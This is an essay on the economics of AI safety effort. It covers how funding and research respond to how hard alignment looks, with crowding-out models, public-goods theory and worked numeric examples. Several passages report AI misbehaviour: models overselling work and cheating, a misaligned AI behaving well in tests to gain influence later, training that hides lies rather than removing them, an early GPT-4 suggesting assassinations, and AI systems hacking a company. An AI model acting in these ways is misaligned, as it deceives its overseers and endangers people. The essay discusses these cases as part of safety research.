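# How AI safety effort responds to the apparent difficulty of alignment, and what that does to the value of one contribution

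## Why the amount of safety work depends on how hard safety looks

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including in untested situations. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and accidents. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, charities and a few government bodies. They mainly worry that a system more capable than its overseers could pursue its own aims, gather power to achieve them, and resist correction.

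The amount of AI safety work depends partly on how dangerous AI looks to the people who set budgets, hire staff and write laws, and AI can look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anyone deciding whether to make a grant, take a research job or campaign for a law therefore has to estimate both how hard alignment is and what everyone else will do about it.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Alignment is easy if making advanced AI safe takes little work beyond what developers already do to make it useful, and hard if it takes a lot more. A difficulty world is a possible world in which alignment takes a given amount of this extra work. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of such worlds. It starts with worlds where alignment is trivial and moves up to worlds where it is about as hard as building the steam engine, then the Apollo programme, then solving P versus NP, a question in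 theoretical computer science that had been unsolved for half a century when he drew the scale. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the scale into finer steps, from very easy to impossible.

A coarser division into three kinds of scenario, from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is enough for most purposes. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and the right course is not to build one.

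Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. The hardest version of the problem concerns systems whose work people can no longer check, and good behaviour in systems they can check may not carry over to those.

Some of the record so far is encouraging. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for such shifts is that developers have released models in small steps and have been able to fix faults between releases. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that if early human-level systems follow instructions reliably, developers could run thousands of them at high speed to do the remaining alignment research.

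Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, was less optimistic about much the same record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called the models of the time pretty well aligned but argued that the reasons for expecting difficulty had hardly begun to apply. People could still read a transcript and see whether a model had misbehaved. The misaligned models that researchers had found were easy to catch because they stated their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. He worried most about heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe by that route at 20–25%, and almost two years later he thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

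People disagree even about how aligned current models are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models, mostly two of Anthropic's, that oversold their work, skipped the difficult parts of a task and sometimes cheated without making it clear. It finds that AI is improving faster at making work look good than at making it good. It also predicts that developers will likely have largely fixed these particular faults within a year, but that similar ones will very likely persist wherever the work is very hard to check. Safety research is often very hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that if AI agents take over more of this research, they could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending sabotage.

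### What the usual reasoning holds fixed

The marginal value of a contribution, such as one more researcher, grant or month of delay, is how much it changes the chance of a good outcome. People usually think about this by taking everyone else's work as given and asking at what level of alignment difficulty an extra contribution would matter most. Anthropic reasons this way when it says that safety research is most likely to have an outsized effect in intermediate scenarios. If alignment is easy, things go well regardless, and in the hardest scenarios research barely changes the risk.

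Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, also divides possible worlds, but by whether engineers can try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that humanity probably survives where they can, so people who want to lower the risk should mostly work on the worlds where this process fails.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a more careful version of this argument for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate. If we don't know how hard a problem is, we also don't know how much work it will take, which makes it hard to compare projects by weighing their benefits against the resources they need. Cotton-Barratt's answer, as restated in *Areas of endeavour*, is that the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit. If a problem might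 take ten person-years or ten thousand, any given doubling is about as likely as the next to solve it. Going from 100 researchers to 200 is then worth about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and one extra researcher is worth about ten times more in the smaller field.

The value of extra safety work depends heavily on how much work others are doing, and the usual reasoning assumes that amount is the same however hard alignment is. Suppose alignment needs 100 units of work in an easy world, 1,000 in a middling one and 10,000 in a hard one, and the field supplies 900 in all three. An extra unit then looks useful only in the middling world. But the 900 is a guess about other people's behaviour, which may change with how hard alignment looks. If models behave so well in the easy world that budgets shrink and the field supplies only 90 units, a few more may determine whether alignment is solved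 there. If public failures in the hard world push the total to 9,500, extra work there is no longer futile.

Both possibilities are plausible. Hubinger allowed that developers could fail even at steam-engine difficulty, though he did not expect them to. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, has written, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, misjudging total safety effort can matter as much as misjudging the difficulty itself. Total safety effort here means all the money, labour, computing power and delay that everyone together puts into making AI safe.

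The usual reasoning also leaves out how other people respond to the contribution. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often define the counterfactual too narrowly. A donor may assume that without their grant the world would be the same except for one missing project, when in fact a company would have paid for the project a few months later.

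### Who responds, to what, and with what

AI companies respond to threats to their business, such as the brand damage, lawsuits and prospect of regulation named in the same post. As an example of the sums at stake in another industry, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Companies also respond to their own test results. A developer that finds a fault can assign more staff and computing power to it, run further tests, retrain the model, postpone the release or drop the product.

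Governments contribute to safety work mostly by passing rules that require companies to do it, and they tend to act after incidents and when voters are worried. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to bans that would not be considered in calmer times. The September 2026 post describes companies and governments reassessing the danger after AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July of that year.

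Donors can contribute only money, but they can shift it quickly between quite different kinds of work. After the July incident, the same post urged them to fund political advocacy and research on how to verify a treaty, arguing that further public failures might give prepared campaigners an opportunity.

Researchers' career choices depend partly on how hard alignment looks. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thought current strategies would be enough. A reader commenting on Hubinger's essay argued that alignment was on track, largely thanks to Anthropic, and that people outside the company should therefore do something else. The reader added that things would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working but expected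 the problem to get harder.

In that exchange, the reader's evidence that alignment was going well came from a period when many people were working on it. If enough of them took his advice, there would no longer be many people working on it.

### Using a dangerous technology less

People can also respond to danger by not using the technology. Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would avoid flying rather than crash constantly. If nobody can give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, one should expect poor sales rather than many dead cats. He guesses that self-driving cars will be very safe by the time they are common, perhaps too safe, because they could have replaced human drivers earlier. On this view, a hard safety problem mainly slows adoption, which limits the harm even if nobody solves the problem.

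This is a serious reason for optimism, and Carlsmith thinks it holds for systems that visibly misbehave. He worries about systems that behave well enough to be worth using but would still seek power in circumstances the tests did not cover. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people and rewarding them with food for useful work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections for their users and make them rich. Even people who knew the chimpanzees might turn on them would find it hard to refuse such help, especially once their rivals were using it.

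Two features of AI make the problem worse. Unlike a plane, a capable AI system with its own aims would have reason to appear safer than it is by behaving well in tests, so that it could gain influence later. Training can also hide a fault without fixing it. Penalising a model for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies people can catch.

*When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety research makes companies more likely to deploy AI, because it makes AI do more of what people want. If safety is really hard, a system that people believe is safe when they deploy it probably is not.

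### Four cases

Apparent difficulty is how hard safety looks to the people who decide how much safety work to do. It can match the true difficulty, overstate it or understate it, and history and recent AI research include examples of each.

Some problems look easy and are easy, so the little effort they receive is enough. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues argued that training a model purely to predict text was unlikely to give it dangerous aims of its own. Developers have since trained far larger models this way, and by late 2025 Hubinger had lowered his estimate of the chance that such training would lead to a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%.

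Until its harm appears, a technology with hidden dangers gives much the same test results as a safe one, so it attracts much the same safety effort, which is far too little. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. He argues that no laboratory test could have exposed the harm, because the damage took decades of large-scale use to appear. In another of his examples, a problem is hidden more quickly when a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they make the program fail silently. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios for AI might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

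The difficulty of climate change was plain for decades. As Carlsmith recounts, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still growing when he wrote in 2021. Warnings led to more effort, but many emitters each had reasons to keep emitting, and the effort fell short of what the problem required.

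Some problems look hard and turn out easier. In 2019, leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Most advanced systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and it was unclear how anyone would teach them this. Training on vast amounts of human writing later supplied much of that understanding almost as a by-product, though a model that understands human values need not act on them. Overestimating a danger can also do harm. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the United States and other countries cut back nuclear power too far after well-known accidents.

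### Crowding out and crowding in

When someone contributes safety work, others may respond by doing more or less of their own. Crowding out happens when they do less. Suppose a foundation pays ten researchers to test a company's models for dangerous behaviour, and the company hires four fewer testers because some of its testing is now done for free. Total safety effort rises by six people instead of ten. The response rate is the amount that others add or withdraw for each unit contributed, which here is minus 0.4. At minus one, crowding out is complete, and the contribution leaves total effort unchanged.

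Crowding in is the opposite: one person's work leads others to do more. Suppose a researcher shows that a widely used model deceives its testers, and a government sets up a team to study the problem. The response rate is then positive, and the total amount of safety work rises by more than the researcher's own contribution. A problem can also crowd in effort without anyone's contribution, just by becoming visible. A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of a catastrophe, that could lead people to take the risk more seriously.

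The rate probably differs a good deal between kinds of work. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical research adds to the total because nobody else was likely to do it, while experimental research adds less. The rate may also differ between difficulty worlds. Ten testers might displace a company's own staff in a world where AI looks harmless, but if AI looks dangerous, the same ten might find the fault that persuades the company to hire fifty more.

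## How to calculate one contribution's value when others respond

A contribution's value depends on how much good an extra unit of total safety effort does and on how much the contribution changes total effort once everyone has adjusted.

### The formula

Let P be the probability that advanced AI turns out safe, E total safety effort and d the difficulty of alignment. P rises with E and falls as d rises. One contributor supplies x units of effort and everyone else supplies R, so

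E = x + R.

Write P_E for the increase in P from one more unit of total effort at a given difficulty. If the contributor adds one unit, others change their own effort by the response rate, r, and total effort changes by 1 + r. So

marginal value = P_E × (1 + r).

In the usual reasoning, r is zero. In the earlier example, ten testers displaced four company staff, so r was minus 0.4 and each tester was worth 60% of what a simple count would give.

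The response rate has two parts, because others respond both to the work itself and to what it does to apparent difficulty, s:

r = direct displacement + (others' extra effort per unit of s) × (change in s per unit of x).

Direct displacement is zero or negative, since nobody needs to do work that someone else has done. People generally do more when safety looks harder, so the sign of the rest of the response depends on whether the contribution makes safety look harder or easier. Suppose the ten testers displace four staff but also find a fault so worrying that the company hires seven more people. The response rate is minus 0.4 plus 0.7, or 0.3, and total effort rises by 13 people. A team that quietly repaired the same fault might make safety look easier and lead others to do less.

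The formula is for contributions that are small compared with the total. A very large one would change P_E as well.

### Three worlds in numbers

Nobody knows how P really depends on effort and difficulty, so the numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. A simple choice is

P = E/(E + d).

The probability of success, P, is then one half when effort, E, equals difficulty, d. One more unit of effort raises P by d/(E + d)², or equivalently P(1 − P)/E. An extra unit therefore raises P most when the outcome is uncertain and total effort is small.

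The usual assumption is that total effort is the same however hard alignment is, say 100 units. If the difficulty is 10, 100 or 1,000, the chance of success is 91%, 50% or 9% respectively, and an extra unit of effort adds about 0.0008, 0.0025 or 0.0008 to that chance. The extra unit is therefore worth about three times as much at the middle difficulty as at either of the others, which is the standard argument for concentrating on intermediate scenarios.

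Now suppose effort follows apparent difficulty, so that the easy world gets 20 units, the middling world 100 and the hard world 400. A fourth case is a hard world that looks easy and so gets only 20. Suppose also that others withdraw more effort where more people are already working. For each unit contributed, they withdraw nothing in the two cases with 20 units, 0.3 units in the middling world, and 0.6 units in the hard world with 400.

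| World | Difficulty | Total effort | Chance of success | Value of an extra unit (P_E) | Response rate | Value after others respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 20 | 67% | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Middling | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.0025 | −0.3 | 0.0018 |
| Hard, looks hard | 1,000 | 400 | 29% | 0.0005 | −0.6 | 0.0002 |
| Hard, looks easy | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.00096 | 0 | 0.00096 |

The easy world is now the best place to contribute, even before any displacement. Others have cut their effort so much that a problem 100 units would very probably have solved now has a one-in-three chance of going wrong. This result holds only if effort falls close to what the problem requires. If the difficulty were 1 instead of 10, 20 units would give a 95% chance of success, and an extra unit would be worth 0.0023, slightly less than in the middling world.

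In the hard world, an extra unit is worth nearly twice as much if the world looks easy as it is if the world looks hard. After displacement, it is worth nearly five times as much. But the displacement figures are guesses, and swapping them reverses the order. If others withdrew 0.6 units when the hard world looks easy and none when it looks hard, an extra unit would be worth about 0.0004 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second.

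A contributor in a world that looks easy can't tell whether it is easy or much harder than it looks. If the two are equally likely, an extra unit of work is worth about 0.006 on average, and 92% of that comes from the world that really is easy. On this curve, the main reason to contribute when AI looks safe is that a modest problem may be getting slightly too little work. The chance that the problem is much harder adds far less, because going from 20 units to 21 barely helps against a difficulty of 1,000.

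### When small efforts achieve almost nothing

Some problems need a good deal of work before anything useful comes of it. A curve of this kind is

P = E²/(E² + d²).

The probability of success, P, is still 50% when effort, E, equals difficulty, but the first few units of effort raise it very little. One more unit raises P by 2P(1 − P)/E.

This changes the comparison between the two hard worlds. In the one that looks hard, 400 units give about a 14% chance of success, and an extra unit adds 0.0006. In the other, 20 units give a 0.04% chance, and an extra unit adds 0.00004. A contribution is therefore worth about fifteen times as much in the hard world that looks hard, and still six times as much after others there withdraw 0.6 units for each unit contributed.

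On this curve, an extra unit of effort in the hard world becomes more valuable as others contribute more, until total effort reaches about 577 units. Little effort by others is therefore not enough to make a contribution valuable, because the contribution must also have a realistic chance of changing the outcome.

Each curve is plausible for some kinds of work. Testing a single model can turn up a fault on the first day, while an agreement to slow AI development may do little until most of the leading developers have joined.

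### Why others withdraw effort

A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they have contributed to it. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good, and economists have a theory of what happens when people contribute to such goods voluntarily.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, modeled people who each split their income between private purchases and one public good. They care how much of the public good there is, but not who paid for it. Suppose two people each give $33, and someone moves $10 of income from the first to the second. The first now gives $23 and the second $43, so the total is still $66. Warr proved that the total stays the same even if one of them cares far more about the public good than the other.

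In the proof, people give until another dollar of giving would bring them no more satisfaction than another dollar of private spending. At fixed prices, that condition makes each contributor's private spending depend only on the total amount of the public good. Warr then added up everyone's budgets, so that total income minus total giving equals total private spending. Because private spending depends only on the total amount of the public good, individual incomes don't appear in the equation, and moving money between contributors can't change that amount.

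This result, the neutrality theorem, implies that if a government taxes every contributor a dollar and spends the money on the public good, each contributor gives a dollar less. Total funding stays the same, so the response rate is minus one.

Warr noted that the theorem holds only if everyone who gains or loses money already contributes, and nobody loses more than they were giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended the analysis to larger transfers and found that these alter the total because they change who contributes. For example, a person who gives nothing and loses $10 has no gift to cut, so they must spend less on private goods. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a case from work by Cornes and Sandler in which moving money from people who give nothing to someone who gives can leave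 all of them better off. Neutrality also requires contributors to ignore their own effect on prices, as *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* points out. A foundation large enough to push up safety researchers' salaries would find it hard to ignore that effect.

### How much an outside contribution adds

A new researcher or foundation usually brings in resources that were not going to safety before. Unlike moving money between existing contributors, this raises total effort. A small model gives the size of the increase.

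Suppose there are n identical donors, each with income w. Each cares about their own consumption, c, and about total safety effort, E, and has the utility

(1 − a) ln c + a ln E.

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the donor cares about safety. Because of the logarithms, each additional dollar matters less than the last. An outside contributor adds x.

Moving a dollar from consumption to safety costs a donor (1 − a)/c and gains a/E. Donors stop giving when these are equal, which happens when

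c = E(1 − a)/a.

All the money goes either to consumption or to safety, so nw + x = nc + E. Putting in the value of c gives

E = a(nw + x)/(a + n(1 − a)).

Each unit from outside therefore raises total effort by

a/(a + n(1 − a)).

With one donor who weighs safety and consumption equally, each outside unit raises total safety funding by half a unit. With ten such donors it raises the total by only 9% of a unit, and with a hundred by about 1%. Every donor responds to the outside money by spending a little more on themselves, and with many donors these small withdrawals add up to nearly the whole contribution. Donors who care more about safety withdraw less, so if a is 0.9, the total still rises by 47% of each outside unit with ten donors. If a is 0.7, the response rate with a single donor is minus 0.3, the rate used in the table, and with three or four donors it is about minus 0.6.

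### Why displacement can vanish in easy-looking worlds

Donors who give nothing have nothing to withdraw. In this model a donor gives only if

w > E(1 − a)/a,

where E is the effort that already exists without them.

Suppose companies do 20 units of safety work for commercial reasons, and ten potential donors have incomes of 100 each. If AI looks safe and a is only 0.1, a donor would need an income above 180 before giving anything. Nobody gives, so total effort stays at 20 units, and one more unit from outside raises the total by a full unit. If AI looks dangerous and a is 0.5, the donors give and total effort is about 93 units. One more unit from outside raises that total by only 0.09 units.

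This is why the response rate is zero in the table's two easy-looking worlds. The reasoning holds only if the companies keep doing their 20 units whatever others do, and a company might well cut back if outsiders offered to do the work for free.

The same example shows how much a contribution can achieve by changing minds. Donors start to give once a passes one-sixth. Research that raised a from 0.1 to 0.5 would bring in more than 70 units from people who had been giving nothing. That is many times what the research would add as one more unit of work.

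### Donors who want to give their own money

Real donors often care whether they gave the money themselves. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) built a model that allows for guilt, social pressure and the pleasure of giving, which he called a warm glow. Donors don't get this warm glow from someone else's gift, so they reduce their own giving by less than the other person gave.

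Suppose a single donor with $100 gives $50, and an outsider then gives $10. In the model above, if the donor cares only about total effort and consumption, with equal weights, they cut their gift by $5. If half the weight on total effort moves to the size of the donor's own gift, the cut is about $2.30. A donor who cares only about their own gift and consumption doesn't cut the gift at all.

Andreoni showed that in the pure altruism model, the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. The model therefore describes charities such as the American Red Cross poorly, which is one reason to take warm glow seriously. Warm glow also means that transfers are no longer neutral. In Andreoni's warm-glow model, moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises total giving.

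Something like warm glow could matter for AI safety. A company may want a reputation for doing its own safety research, or a government may want its own testing institute, and neither gets that when somebody else does the work. Organisations that care only whether a particular test happens have more reason to stop working on it once an outsider runs it.

AI safety also consists of many kinds of work, and Warr's proof does not extend directly to several public goods that people provide voluntarily. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found that voluntary giving then typically produces the wrong mix of goods as well as too little in total. A contributor can therefore limit displacement by choosing work that others neglect, or a complement that makes other people's work more useful, such as a shared set of tests. A substitute, which replaces work others would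 have done, encourages them to stop doing it.

A donor can also give others a reason to do more by paying only when they pay. Faias and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Liu that small matching grants make everyone better off in this kind of model if everyone already contributes.

### What happens to displaced money

People who withdraw money or labour from a project use it for something else, which may also have value. GiveWell, which recommends charities, has tried to include that value in its estimates.

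GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. Counting everyone's costs equally gives $10 per life. GiveWell prefers to credit the charity with the 750 extra lives and count only its own $5,000, which gives about $6.67 per life.

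The formula can include the same correction. Let v be the value of a unit of other people's resources in its alternative use, compared with its value as safety effort. Then

marginal value = P_E × (1 + r(1 − v)).

In the pill example, the government adds a dollar for each dollar the charity spends, so r is 1. The government's other projects save half as many lives per dollar, so v is 0.5, and each of the charity's dollars counts as 1.5.

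GiveWell makes such estimates for real grants. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) considers a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates that if it did not pay, the chance that one of two large international funders would do so is 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. One of these funders is the Global Fund, and GiveWell values the other uses of its money at about 14% as much as the programme. If the same figure is used for both funders, the formula gives a grant about 83% of its full value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo.

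When a reader asked where such probabilities came from, a GiveWell staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked them by looking at whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. Across nine charities in 2017, the corrections based on these probabilities multiplied estimated cost-effectiveness by between 0.8 and 2, compared with counting all costs equally. A government may also later take over a programme that a charity has shown to work, but GiveWell leaves this slower effect out of the calculation and weighs it separately.

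With AI, the alternative use of displaced resources could be harmful. Suppose a company moves its displaced safety engineers to work on making models more capable, and each does half as much harm there as they did good before, so v is −0.5. At a response rate of −0.6, the contribution keeps only a tenth of its value, and at −0.7 it does slightly more harm than good. If a displaced donor instead pays for other safety work, total safety effort has not fallen.

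### Contributing before others respond

Governments take years to pass laws, and new researchers take years to train. If dangerous AI arrives before they respond, early contributors will have done a larger share of the work.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. It uses Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule for problems of unknown difficulty, in which the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The first curve above gives the same rule if every order of magnitude of difficulty is equally likely and total effort doesn't depend on difficulty.

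Cotton-Barratt's comparison multiplies three ratios. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied rough estimates, and he took the median of each:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as well suited to the early scenario, because people can see near problems more clearly.
- The later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total.

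Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so work on the early scenario looked roughly three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely. Individual estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, the product falls below one half, and work on the later scenario would be more valuable.

This calculation sets the response rate to zero, which Cotton-Barratt did not believe, so he built a second model in which work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. Suppose a field has done 100 units of work so far and will have done 1,000 by the time the work is needed. An extra unit now becomes ten by then, a response rate of plus nine, but each of those ten is worth a tenth as much as it would be if the field had stayed at 100. The two effects cancel, so only the amount of work done so far matters. The median estimate was that the early scenario had received a third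 as much work to date as the later one. Multiplying three by 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of the early scenario. He added that this conclusion depended heavily on the logarithmic rule. If small efforts achieve almost nothing, as on the second curve above, the field may be too small for one more person to matter when danger comes early.

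A contribution's value also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Early researchers might choose the wrong problem or lack tools that later researchers will have, and others might have done the work anyway. Ord thought building a movement was different, because an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that must proceed in stages also needs an early start, since extra people at the end can't do all the stages at once.

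Early research displaces later work when others would eventually have done the same research anyway. If AI arrives late, others may have time to reach the same results, and the response rate approaches minus one. This kind of research has most of its value if AI arrives early, because nobody else would have time to do it.

Ord was writing when the median expert in a survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, revisits the question with much nearer dates, comparing worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, governments and philanthropists have longer to notice the danger and spend more on it, so the world is likelier to cope without any one contributor's help. But existing contributors also have longer to build up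 money, staff and understanding. Forethought concludes that people who can start useful work now probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by focusing on the early scenarios. It expects funders to achieve more in somewhat later ones, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put the median date for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned) at 2038, with about a one-in-five chance that it would come within five years. He urged governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival. He thought people already working on AI risk were preparing heavily for one, and might even be betting on it. Early scenarios become less neglected as more of these people choose them for looking neglected.

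## Which safety work companies would pay for anyway

AI companies already pay for a lot of safety work, because few customers want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data. When outsiders do some of this work, how much the companies cut back depends largely on whether it would have earned them money.

### The commercial argument

The September 2026 forum post describes a company that divides its budget between safety, which protects its business, and capabilities, which give it better models to sell. The company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders then do some of the same safety work, the company earns less from its next dollar of safety spending, so it moves money into capabilities.

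A small model gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose the company has a budget B, spends S of it on safety and the rest on capabilities, and gets x dollars' worth of equivalent safety work free from outside. Its return is

a ln(S + x) + (1 − a) ln(B − S),

where a measures how much safety contributes to its profits. The company earns most when

S + x = a(B + x),

so each outside dollar raises total safety spending by a. With a budget of $100 million and a equal to 0.1, the company spends $10 million on safety if it gets no help. Given $5 million of outside work, it cuts its own safety spending to $5.5 million and puts the other $4.5 million into capabilities. The response rate is minus 0.9. At that rate, the outside work does no good on balance if a dollar of capability spending does even one-ninth as much harm as a dollar of safety spending does good.

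These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the company having a fixed budget. A company that could raise any amount of money at a given cost would cut its safety spending by the full $5 million, but it would have no reason to spend more on capabilities. A company also cannot cut more than it was spending. In the example, its safety spending reaches zero once outsiders supply about $11 million, and every outside dollar after that adds a full dollar to the total. According to the post, companies' safety budgets are small enough that the money freed for capabilities is a minor worry, and the larger loss is that the outside work achieves so little.

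The same reasoning applies to jobs. On this view, someone a company hires to train models not to take harmful actions adds roughly nothing through that work, because the company would have hired someone else. If they are unusually able, the company also saves the extra salary it would have had to pay to attract an equally good person with no special concern about AI. An outside researcher who publishes such work saves money for every company that uses it.

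The author makes three exceptions. People who worry about catastrophe may do the job better than whoever would have replaced them, particularly if they refuse superficial fixes that leave a model deceptive. Some companies may spend more on preventing catastrophe than profit requires. Some research would help prevent a catastrophe but does little for a company's business, so the company has no existing spending on it to cut.

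The author also doubts that donors have lost much to displacement so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work that bears on catastrophe. That reason became stronger after the Hugging Face incident, so the author advises funders to take displacement more seriously now.

### When safety sells

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, which advises governments, international organisations and foundations. Alignment work reduces accidents and misuse, but it also makes models more useful, and developers already have strong reasons to pay for that. Public money spent mainly on making models more useful may therefore replace money that developers would have spent anyway.

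The same technique can often make a model both more useful and safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, can teach a model to write better summaries or to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI first used it to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI progress, that early version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI then trained the model further to make it less harmful. It had an obvious commercial reason to do so, so a foundation that had offered to pay for the further training would probably have added little.

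Companies still have reasons to neglect the largest risks. Competition pushes them to spend on whatever gives them an advantage over rivals. They can quickly tell from benchmarks and customers whether a model has become more useful, but it is much harder to tell whether the chance of a catastrophe has fallen. A company also keeps much of the profit from its models while bearing only part of the harm from a disaster. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public funders to favour work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves products, such as detecting when a model behaves in unfamiliar ways and deliberately building misaligned models to study. Reviewers disagreed about some of these examples. A funder with a large budget would also soon have to support work with more commercial value.

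Some safety improvements can do harm because a company bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by deploying a model and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. It deploys if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain $20 billion from the model and lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so it benefits only if the chance is below 0.2%. Research that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% leads the developer to deploy, which raises society's expected loss from a catastrophe from zero to $500 billion. If the developer was going to deploy anyway, the same research would reduce that expected loss by $1 trillion.

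Guest and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds a dangerous valley, and they suggest that governments license risky models so that developers can't decide alone. They still expect public funding for alignment to do a lot of good if funders take such precautions.

### Safety work done for other reasons

Many academics do research that helps with AI safety without intending to prevent a catastrophe, such as studying how to make models cope with unfamiliar data or how to see what a model has learned. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, tried to estimate how much this work adds.

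The post estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Its author then guessed what share of their work overlapped with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI, and assumed that this work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem. Even so, the academic contribution came out at the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's, or a higher one. The author had little confidence in the exact figures.

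The result is less surprising given how small the dedicated field was. About 110 of its researchers had published in 2019, by one of the post's counts. With the 80% discount, 550 academics would match them, or about 0.6% of the 90,000. A commenter would not have been too surprised if research by people unaware of the danger were 98% less useful, in which case it would take 5,500 academics, or about 6%.

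Buck Shlegeris, who later became head of Redwood Research, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other goals would probably not help much with some of the core problems. He gave the post's estimate about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He guessed that the dedicated field did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value. That still leaves about 30% to everyone else, so his view differed from the post's less on how much outsiders would contribute than on which problems they would solve. Another commenter pointed out that some parts of safety are complements. If a safe system must be both aligned and robust, plenty of work on robustness can't make up for too little on alignment.

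A field can look crowded while its hardest problem gets little attention. Someone who deployed AI models in hospital radiology clinics said their team had to build extra models to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. They said other companies faced similar problems and had enormous commercial reasons to solve them. But they thought more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how models actually work.

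Academics who work for their own reasons don't stop when a donor funds a safety project, so they need not make the response rate more negative. But their work does add to total effort. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, if there is twice as much relevant work as previously thought, an extra unit is worth half as much. The balance between universities and companies has also changed since 2020. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI companies doing more and more of the safety research themselves, which makes commercial displacement more important than it was when universities did a larger share.

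### Problems that leaders can and can't see

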